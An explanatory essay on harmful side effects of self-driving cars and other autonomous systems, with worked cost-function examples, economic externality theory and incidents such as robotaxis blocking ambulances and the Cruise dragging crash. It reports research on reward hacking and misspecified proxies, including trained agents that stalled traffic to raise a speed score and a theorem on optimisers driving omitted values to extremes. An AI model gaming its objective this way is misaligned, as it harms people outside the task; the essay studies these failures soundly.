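# Harmful side effects of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, and the case for safety research alongside capability research

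## What are side effects and externalities?

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They can do a task well and still harm people who have nothing to do with it. Artificial intelligence researchers call such harms side effects. Economists have an older, overlapping concept, the externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders.

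A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, is taking someone home at night. Barriers close off half of the street ahead, and people are walking in the road. The software finds no way forward that scores as safe enough, so the car stops in its lane. An ambulance comes up behind it with the siren on and cannot get past. The passenger is safe and the car has hit nobody, but a patient has to wait longer for the ambulance.

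Something similar happened in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. A Waymo robotaxi stopped sideways across a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reported that Waymo said the car had begun a U-turn to clear the way, and that the head of the ambulance service did not believe the episode affected any patient.

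The car's *objective* is the quantity that its designers built or trained it to maximise or minimise, which is roughly progress towards the destination, made safely and smoothly. The blocked lane is a *side effect*, a change a system causes in the world that is not part of its assigned task. The patient's delay is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision or transaction that caused it. The company sold the passenger a ride, and the patient had no part in that transaction.

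### How a self-driving car selects a path

"Objective" is meant fairly literally here, because many self-driving cars use a formula to score every movement they might make. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes such a formula for a research system that learned from recorded human driving.

The car's software first combines recent sweeps from a laser scanner with a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. It then divides an area 140 metres long and 80 metres wide into small squares and estimates how likely a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian is to occupy each square, at half-second intervals over the next five seconds. Next it generates possible paths, such as keeping to the lane, changing lane, edging round an obstacle or stopping. A cost function scores each path, and the car takes the one with the lowest score. The cycle then repeats. In the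 simulated tests, the car drove for a tenth of a second before planning again.

If τ stands for a candidate path, the car selects the τ that minimises

f(τ) = f_o(τ) + f_r(τ)

The first part, f_o, is the safety penalty. It grows with the probability that the path runs through occupied space, and it also penalizes moving fast near space that may be occupied. The second part, f_r, penalizes crossing lane or road boundaries, speeding, overrunning a red light or stop sign, straying from the route, and accelerating or steering harshly. It also rewards distance covered along the lane. Each item has a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the path a human driver took gets a lower total penalty than the alternatives.

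No item on the list covers delay to other road users. The system sorts other vehicles by whether they are stationary and how their movement relates to the car's own route. It has no separate class for emergency vehicles, so it would treat an ambulance only as occupied space. Training on human driving can change the weights of the listed items but cannot add a new item. The reward for progress will often clear the road anyway, since a car that moves on also stops blocking whoever is behind it, but this fails when stopping scores best.

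Suppose, for example, that the formula deducts 4 points for the progress lost by stopping and 6 points for edging round the obstruction (4 for the risk of touching a pedestrian and 2 for crossing a lane line). The car stops because that has the smaller penalty. If the formula also deducted 5 points for holding up an ambulance, the penalty for stopping would rise to 9 and the car would edge round. That might not be the right choice, because the people in the road would bear the extra risk.

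Older vehicles had similar lists. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes a car named Bertha whose cost function rewarded keeping to the middle of its corridor at a set speed and penalised strong acceleration, abrupt changes in acceleration and fast turning. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won a 2007 urban race for driverless vehicles, selected its path by safety and comfort. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) acknowledges that even comfort is hard to express as a number. The time a stranger loses is probably harder to quantify, since customers can at least complain about discomfort.

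Commercial developers disclose much less. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a broadly similar sequence, in which models perceive the scene, predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, which a separate layer checks. The company trains its driving models in simulation, using rewards and penalties to encourage driving that it calls safe, comfortable and compliant. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an automated evaluator looks for faults ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Feedback from "riders and communities" also helps identify problems, so complaints from outsiders could lead to changes in the software. But neither post lists the rewards or their weights, so readers can't tell whether Waymo's objective includes delay to others, and blaming an incident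 on a missing term is an inference.

The step-by-step outline does not fit every car, either. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems. In the purest version, one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a car may have no list of penalties to inspect, in which case its objective is whatever its training rewarded.

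A self-driving car can block a road even when its objective is sound. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes how seagulls standing in a Boston street brought self-driving cars to a halt. Avoiding obstacles was a good aim, but the software lacked the knowledge that a car can creep forward until the birds move, which the developers later added. Similarly, a planner heavily penalised for obstructing ambulances would still obstruct one that its sensors failed to recognise.

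### Externalities, and making someone pay for them

Economists define externalities as effects on people not directly involved in a transaction. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, describes how decisions by households and firms can have such effects. The standard treatment goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who observed in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product of their operations (what the business itself gains), not the social net product (gains and losses to everybody). When the two differ, self-interest no longer steers resources to their best use for society.

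*Pigovian tax* recounts Pigou's example of a factory built in the middle of a crowded neighbourhood. The factory makes the streets more congested and deprives the neighbours of daylight and some of their health. Neither the builder nor the factory's customers pay for this harm.

*Internalising* a cost means making whoever causes it bear it, through liability, tax, rules or design. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others, as Helbling explains. Suppose a factory earns £100 a day from a furnace whose smoke does £130 of damage a day next door. The owner runs the furnace if there is no tax, but a tax of £130 a day would lead the owner to shut it down, or to fit a filter if one costs less than £100 a day. The authorities need not know in advance which remedy is cheaper.

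Liability for damage works similarly. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase reported that most economists had concluded from Pigou's analysis that those who cause damage should be liable for it, and then criticised that conclusion. One alternative is private bargaining, in which the neighbours pay the factory to pollute less and both sides benefit. That may work for neighbours, but it is hard to picture an ambulance patient bargaining with a robotaxi company, since neither can know beforehand that they will meet.

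Regulators have begun to make companies internalise some of the harm from blocked roads. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. California will now penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The bystander's video from Austin ran for nearly two minutes, and a delay of that length would incur no penalty under this rule, even if it harmed a patient.

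### Where the two ideas come apart

A side effect can be welcome. In one example from *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a cleaning robot opens a window to clean it on a hot day, and the people in the room may be glad of the air. A side effect can also do harm without producing an externality in the economist's sense. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. If the owner lived alone, this harmed only the person who had chosen to run the machine. They also describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is both a side effect and an externality.

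An externality can be intended. A shopkeeper might install a device that emits a shrill tone to drive teenagers off the pavement. Their discomfort is the device's purpose, so it is not a side effect, but it is an externality because it harms people who had no part in the decision. Designers can also knowingly accept a harm without aiming for it. Rahwan (2017) warns in *Society-in-the-Loop* that self-driving cars may shift risk on to pedestrians if their algorithms put too much weight on the safety of passengers, who own the cars or pay for them. That would be an externality whether or not the company planned the trade-off.

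The textbook section *Social Impact* calls a side effect "something unintended". Defining it as an effect outside the system's assigned task is more useful here, because that also covers harm that a designer foresaw and allowed.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues make the best-known link between side effects and externalities. They trace negative side effects to an objective that covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. When discussing methods that take account of other agents, they describe avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". They add that a machine has no reason to avoid a change that everyone likes.

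Amodei and colleagues propose avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. The proxy is attractive because an engineer can try to measure how much a machine has disturbed its surroundings without first finding out what everybody nearby wants. But a penalty on all disturbance would discourage the robot from opening the window, and it might do little about the shopkeeper's device, whose purpose is its effect on outsiders. Amodei and colleagues also use "externality" differently from economists. They mean harm to the interests of any other agent, humans included, so the owner of the soiled house would count, whereas an economist would first ask who took part in the decision.

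### The car's objective and the company's accounts

Harm to outsiders can be left out of the system's objective, its developer's accounts, or both. A planner gives no weight to anything its cost function omits, so the ambulance's delay does not affect its choice of path. A developer may likewise disregard harm that it does not have to pay for. In Pigou's terms, the patient's loss reduces the social product of the ride but not the private product.

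The resemblance is real but limited. Managers can know about a harm, work out what prevention would cost and decide against it, whereas a formula simply doesn't account for a harm that nobody included in it.

Correcting an externality does not necessarily correct the side effect, or vice versa. If a city charges a company for every minute its cars block an ambulance, the company bears the cost, but its cars will drive the same way until engineers find a way to make the software recognise the ambulance and respond. Conversely, engineers may add a penalty for obstruction to the cars' objective even though nobody would ever have billed the company for it. The two problems are connected because the developer writes the objective, and a developer that does not pay for a harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

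### Safety research and capability research

*Capability research* is work that enables systems to do more, or to do the same things faster or more cheaply. *Safety research* is work meant to reduce the harm that systems cause, whether or not it also makes them more useful. A single project can be both, because the first definition depends on the work's results and the second on its purpose.

The planner that Sadat and colleagues built probably does. In tests on recorded traffic, its planned paths led to a collision within five seconds in 1.78% of cases, compared with 2.94% for the best other planner tested. Its paths were also closer to those human drivers took, and they made almost as much progress along the route. A company could use this improvement to reduce crashes on the same streets or to send its cars onto harder ones.

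In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus in practice on what counts as AI safety. Some researchers and organisations reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a much broader definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on privacy, misinformation and biased algorithms, and would include work on self-driving cars that block ambulances. The definition matters because the boundary of a field affects who receives funding and whom policymakers consult.

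*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harm to individuals, environments or institutions. Read strictly, this definition excludes a company's deliberate decision to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, which the broader definition can include.

Waymo objects to the division for a different reason. It contrasts driving with AI applications that may "optimize for capability first and layer on safety later", and argues that in driving, safety cannot be added after capability. Waymo is describing its own practice, but the point has some force, because a car that cannot avoid pedestrians cannot drive well.

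Defining safety research by its purpose is also awkward, because the same work can count or not depending on the motive. An engineer who builds a siren detector so that ambulances can get through is doing safety research, but a colleague who builds the same detector only to win permits in more cities is not, even though it lets the same ambulances through.

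## Why does a system with one goal damage other things?

A system often damages things its designer left out of the objective, because that damage doesn't lower the score it uses to rank its options. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because going round it would take longer. They warn that an optimiser may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task.

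An omitted variable therefore works like a free resource. The system uses it up whenever doing so buys any gain on the objective.

### A car that stops in its lane

A robotaxi whose software can no longer tell whether the way ahead is clear can either stop where it is, in a lane that other people are using, or pull over to the kerb first. Stopping at once carries a collision risk of 1 in a million. Pulling over raises the risk to 3 in a million, because the car has to keep moving while it is unsure of its surroundings. (All these figures are made up.) The designers have set the penalty for a collision at 1,000,000 points, and the software multiplies that penalty by the probability of a collision.

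| | Stop in the lane | Pull over first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collision cost | 1 | 3 |
| Delay to other people | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total if the objective omits delay | 1 | 3 |
| Total if the objective includes delay | 6 | 3.5 |

With delay left out, the car stops in the lane. With delay included, it pulls over.

In the first choice, the car would have stopped in the lane whether the delay was 50 points or 5,000. It would have stopped there even if pulling over had carried a risk of 1.01 in a million, because stopping in the lane would still have saved a hundredth of a point.

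A better planner can make this worse. Suppose the car could also stop across the mouth of a junction, where drivers can see it from every side. The collision risk is 0.9 in a million and the delay to others is 40 points. A crude planner that considers only two manoeuvres never finds this option, but one that searches more widely finds it and selects it because 0.9 is less than 1. With the same objective, the better planner makes the car slightly safer but delays others much more.

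Including delay in the formula is not enough either, because its weight has to be about right. If the designers counted delay at 44 per cent of its full value, the totals would be 3.2 for stopping and 3.22 for pulling over, so the car would still block the lane. At 45 per cent it would pull over. Somebody also has to judge what the full value should be.

### The theorem about omitted attributes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

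*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so the world cannot have more of everything. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person's true utility, U(s), depends on all L attributes, but the machine receives a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that rewards only J of them, where J < L. The machine then increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

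The first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards. This would raise the proxy, so the machine could not have settled yet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large. Their main theorem shows that it is a disaster when two conditions hold. The first is, loosely, that states of the world far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) The second is that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. If both hold, continuing to optimise the proxy drives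 true utility below any given level, whatever algorithm is used.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of these four values. The squares of the values cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy, which is the goal the system is given, includes only revenue and quality.

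Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the system raises revenue and quality at the expense of the other two, utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than before the system started.

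The early trades are good because revenue is scarce and raising it uses little of the budget. Raising it from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, whereas cutting well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13. Near the end, cutting well-being from 1 to 0 frees only 1 unit, which raises revenue from 7 by about 0.07. The proxy still rises, but the designers lose a full point of well-being, which they value, for that small gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this sort, together with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy their theorem's compactness condition.

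### When continued optimisation does no harm

The loss in the recommender example has a limit, because under a budget of squares the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. Under the theorem, loss is unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources as it falls. A blocked street doesn't meet this condition, because once nobody can get past, the car saves nothing by blocking it further. The delay still grows for as long as the car stays there.

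For trading one attribute for another to become harmful overall, returns must also diminish at some point. If a point of revenue were always worth two points of well-being, and the system could always exchange them one for one, the exchange would always be worthwhile. An attribute left out of the goal is safe if harming it frees no resources for the goal. For example, a car that can pass a dustbin without losing time gains nothing by knocking it over.

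The theorem also assumes that the system pursues one fixed proxy indefinitely. A person who watched the recommender and stopped it at 20 would be better off, and one who kept revising the proxy might do better still. Giving a machine a modest target reduces its reason to seize resources but may not remove it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a machine whose goal is to produce exactly 15 widgets, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from 15. In an uncertain world, the expected penalty is the squared distance between average output and 15, plus the variance of output. Ordinary work can bring the average to 15, but driving the variance unusually low could mean building spare capacity, controlling suppliers and removing anyone who might interrupt production.

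In reports published by NeurIPS, reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) thought the mathematics sound but questioned how much it shows. One wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumption that everything strictly increases with every attribute, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to real problems in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. Another objected that engineers build today's systems for specific tasks and test each objective until performance is acceptable. Both criticisms seem fair for robotaxis. The theorem gives a reason to expect pressure on whatever an objective omits, but it cannot predict how long a particular street will stay blocked.

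Experimental results are also mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software on nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game), then measured how well it did on the true objective. In the traffic setting, the software controlled cars joining a highway among simulated human drivers. It was rewarded for high average speed, but the true aim was to keep the average journey time short. Small neural networks merged the cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Because vehicles on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, this raised the average speed, but the delay to the stopped cars made the average journey longer.

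Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and four did not. One of those four, in the video game, rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true aim.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once somebody optimises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results in which the outcome depends on the *tails* of two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur in each. An option can get a very high proxy score because it is truly excellent or because the proxy badly overstates its merits. If true excellence produces more of the extremes, harder optimisation remains useful. If errors produce more of them, the top-scoring options are increasingly mistakes, and further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate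 Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful.

The size of the error in an objective is a poor guide to the damage. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) define a system's externality as the gap between the social benefit it delivers and the benefit it would deliver if its provider fully understood what benefits society. For example, the provider may know its users' interests but nothing about anyone else's. For a class of smooth problems with diminishing returns, the gap grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving a small error would remove about three-quarters of the gap.

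That reassurance depends on the smoothness. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either pursue its real goal or wait at a staging point on the way. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state that earns little. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the staging point, the plan with the highest average score is to stay there forever. The lane example also changes abruptly, with the true total jumping from 3.5 to 6 when the weight on delay falls from 45 to 44 per cent.

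### A classification of side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven properties, mainly to help designers match remedies to problems. The examples below are theirs, some slightly simplified.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing pedestrians is significant; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
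| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall but cannot unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to the destination has them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs does so often in a building full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box may scratch the wall only 20 per cent of the time |
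| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may detect a scratch without any information that scratches are bad |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Birds in the road halt a car's journey; splashing a pedestrian does not |

Where the lane-stop falls in this scheme depends on the circumstances. The harm is mild if the stop delays the next driver by ten seconds, but it may be irreversible if the stop delays an ambulance. The stop is avoidable where there is a free kerb. It may be rare across all journeys but common on one narrow street.

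A system's exclusive focus on one goal probably matters most when the harm falls on outsiders. Side effects that stop the system from finishing its task show up in the developer's own figures, but according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, those that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for two minutes and then delivers its passenger, a record of completed trips would not distinguish that trip from any other.

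Saisubramanian and colleagues also argue that side effects are not always a sign of misaligned values. Misaligned systems are more likely to produce them, they write, but a system with a legitimate objective can do so because its knowledge is incomplete, as with the cars that halted for Boston's seagulls, or because it is working in conditions unlike those it was trained in. They add that other side effects are unavoidable, and that a user who understands this may accept the system as it is. This last argument is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the user. A car's owner may accept that it splashes pedestrians on wet days, but the pedestrians have not agreed to this.

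### Three causes, and a test

A bystander cannot tell why a robotaxi has stopped in a traffic lane. Its objective may be misspecified, as in the worked example, where the software had accurate information about the options and their risks but the formula left out delay. Pan and colleagues distinguish several ways to misspecify an objective. Designers may give the right items the wrong weights, measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of journey time, or measure the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets without noticing.

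Alternatively, the software may have mistaken a drifting plastic bag for a child, or wrongly predicted that a cyclist would swerve. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. Amodei and colleagues classify such failures separately, as cases where the formal objective is correct and the system would behave properly if its beliefs were accurate.

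The remaining possibility is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a company trains its cars with a heavy penalty for collisions and almost no reward for progress. A car that stops at the slightest doubt will score very well but rarely get passengers to their destinations. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents that write software, notes that reward hacking requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary baseline behaviour, but ending up with a lower true reward than the baseline achieved. Average speed fits this definition, because in normal traffic higher speeds accompany shorter journey times.

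One way to tell whether a harm comes from the objective is to ask whether a more competent system with the same objective would still cause it. Competence here means skill at perceiving, predicting and finding plans that score well. With better perception, the vacuum cleaner would tell hair from dust and leave the woman alone. Better perception would not change what the car in the worked example does, because the figures in its formula were already correct. If anything, greater competence would lead the car that scores by refusing to move to refuse more often.

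The test separates failures of perception and prediction from faults in the objective. It does not separate an ordinary omission from reward hacking, because both are faults in the objective that remain when the system becomes more competent. To tell those two apart, one has to check whether the system did its job. The car in the worked example did its job, making the stop with the lowest collision risk as its designers had asked, but other people suffered the side effects. The software in the slip-road experiment was supposed to shorten journeys but made them longer.

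In some cases greater competence increases the harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed objective based on outcomes produces catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent that managed an energy grid's software but acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause substantial harm. They acknowledge that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. Their theorem concerns extraordinary competence in complex environments, so it has little bearing on where a robotaxi stops today, but it explains why passing a safety check at one level of skill is weak evidence that a system will be safe at the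 next.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

Greater competence can hide a faulty objective. Suppose engineers improve the car in the worked example until the risk of pulling over falls from 3 in a million to 0.8 in a million. The car now pulls over instead of blocking the lane, because the risk of stopping there is higher, at 1 in a million. The test would therefore classify the original stop as a failure of competence. But the formula still omits delay, so the car will block the lane again on any street where pulling over is a little riskier than stopping. Fixing either the car's lack of skill or the gap in its objective would have prevented the original harm.

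It is also possible to blame the objective when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the objective gives delay its proper weight, but the street is nearly empty, so the delay to other people adds only 2 points to the penalty for stopping in the lane. The total penalty is then 3 for stopping and 3.5 for pulling over, so the car stops in the lane and holds someone up. This harm would persist however well the car understood the scene, because stopping is the less harmful option, much like the splashing when every road has puddles.

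Simulators cause a different problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes reward hacking as exploiting a gap in either the requirements or the model of the environment. For example, a developer might penalise delay but train the car in a simulator where every other driver steers round a stopped car. The car would then learn that blocking a lane delays nobody. A more realistic simulator would help, but more training in the same one would not. Whether this counts as a faulty objective or a faulty prediction depends on whether one regards the simulator as part of the task or part of the car's knowledge.

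The answer can also depend on the kind of competence. In Pan and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the software set the level of social distancing under an objective that ignored political cost. Giving it better information about infections left the proxy score about the same and slightly lowered the true reward. In the slip-road experiment, the small networks did no harm that anyone could have classified, and the fault became visible only in larger ones. Four of the nine proxies produced such sudden shifts, so someone watching a steady trend in a system's results would have had little warning.

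The test also assumes that the objective stays fixed while the skill improves. That is reasonable for a planner with a written list of penalties, but less so for a single network that learned to drive from recorded examples, because training on more examples may change the network's effective objective as well as its skill.

If a car has a separate planner, a developer could partly diagnose a recorded incident by replaying it with the sensor errors corrected, but a bystander could not, because they have neither the recording nor the planner. If the planner still chooses the lane when it has the true position and type of every object around the car, misperception was not the cause.

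## How can a car that stops to be safe endanger other people?

A self-driving car that cannot safely continue should stop. Engineers call the stopped state the *minimal risk condition*, and the driving that leads to it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. A human driver who notices smoke under the bonnet pulls over without thinking, but a driverless car needs a rule to do so.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the triggers for a safety stop into faults, reaching the limits of the conditions the car was designed for, and events that nobody planned for. A failed sensor is a fault, for example, while a sudden downpour may take a car outside its designed conditions. The car then carries out the manoeuvre its software rates as least risky, which may end on a hard shoulder, at the kerb or in the traffic lane.

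Stopping lowers a car's crash risk because a stationary car cannot run into anybody, even if its software misreads the scene. Another driver may still run into it, and how likely that is depends on the road. *Automated vehicles* treats a stop in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and a stop on the hard shoulder as usually the least risky option. Stopping in an urban lane is less dangerous than stopping in a motorway lane. "Minimal risk" means only the lowest risk available, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping does not necessarily make the risk acceptable.

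Stopping in the lane of a narrow city street poses little risk to the car, because traffic is slow and a hard collision is unlikely. But the stopped car may block a fire engine. Software that considers only collision risk will therefore tend to stop in the lane on the streets where a blockage does the most harm to others.

### What emergency crews have reported

By August 2023, emergency responders in San Francisco had reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites these figures and notes that none of the incidents was definitively shown to have harmed anyone. They were dangerous because they delayed crews and drew their attention away from emergencies. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district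 with one of the heaviest emergency workloads in the country.

These figures are counts rather than rates, and they don't show how often human drivers got in the way of the same crews. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all the same kinds of mistakes.

The best-known case since then is the Austin shooting of 1 March 2026. CBS News reported that a robotaxi inched forward without clearing the way for an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it off. Crews were on the scene within 57 seconds, so the head of the ambulance service thought that no patient was affected. On a call with only one ambulance, however, the same blockage would delay the first medic to arrive.

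On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference. Its examples included cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Only the blockages can result from excessive caution, because in the other cases the cars kept going when they should have stopped.

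NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". In ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, "functional insufficiency" covers both gaps in the specification and limits on what the technology can do. NHTSA's diagnosis therefore does not show whether developers had asked for the wrong behaviour or the cars had failed to recognise what was in front of them. The letter does not give the number of incidents. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing, that the letter also names no company, sets no performance standard and is not binding.

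Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that first-responder leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, especially Waymo's, appeared to be "backsliding". According to a second-hand summary by AI Directory, San Francisco's fire chief complained that Waymo cars now frequently block fire station exits. Waymo replied that it values such feedback and has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. It also says it provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. A growing fleet would generate more complaints even if each car drove as well as before.

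### The San Francisco blackout

The most detailed record comes from 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these stops, which leaves up to 64 in which somebody had to go and fetch it.

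One of these cars held up an ambulance that the city had dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff first called Waymo's emergency line at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and called again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation. Dispatchers called the company 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

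Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the cars stopped. The company's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. But the software sometimes sends a request for a human to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in the service. The blackout caused a spike in requests, and some cars had to wait for an answer.

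Such a system can jam quickly. Suppose a company has 800 cars, each of which sends one request every four hours, and 20 staff who take a minute to answer each request. The staff receive 200 requests an hour and could answer 1,200, so the cars hardly wait. In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends 15 of those minutes driving and the other 25 stopped in the road.

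Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars got into trouble. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., and most of the reports the city received came after six. After an overloaded phone network stranded a group of robotaxis in 2023, Koopman and Widen asked in 2024 what would happen to robotaxis if a disaster knocked out the traffic signals.

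The test of causes, whether a more competent car with the same objective would still do the harm, gives only a partial answer here. A more competent car would have sent fewer requests for human checks, which would have helped. More staff or an earlier decision to clear the streets would have helped too, and neither involves the car's objective or perception. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer blocked streets, but it may also mean mistakes that the human checks would have caught.

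Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. But it also says its count of incidents is too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.

### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did far worse harm by moving out of the way than the cars in the blackout did by staying where they were.

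On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into a robotaxi's path. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the events. The robotaxi's software had been tracking the other car and the woman, a few feet away, but did not recognise that they were about to collide. The robotaxi braked hard but still struck her, and she was at least partly on its bonnet before it ran her over.

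The robotaxi stopped, and its software lost track of the pedestrian. Almost immediately, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. According to Koopman's shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), one of the car's cameras had her legs partly in view throughout the dragging, but the software did not detect her. She survived with severe injuries.

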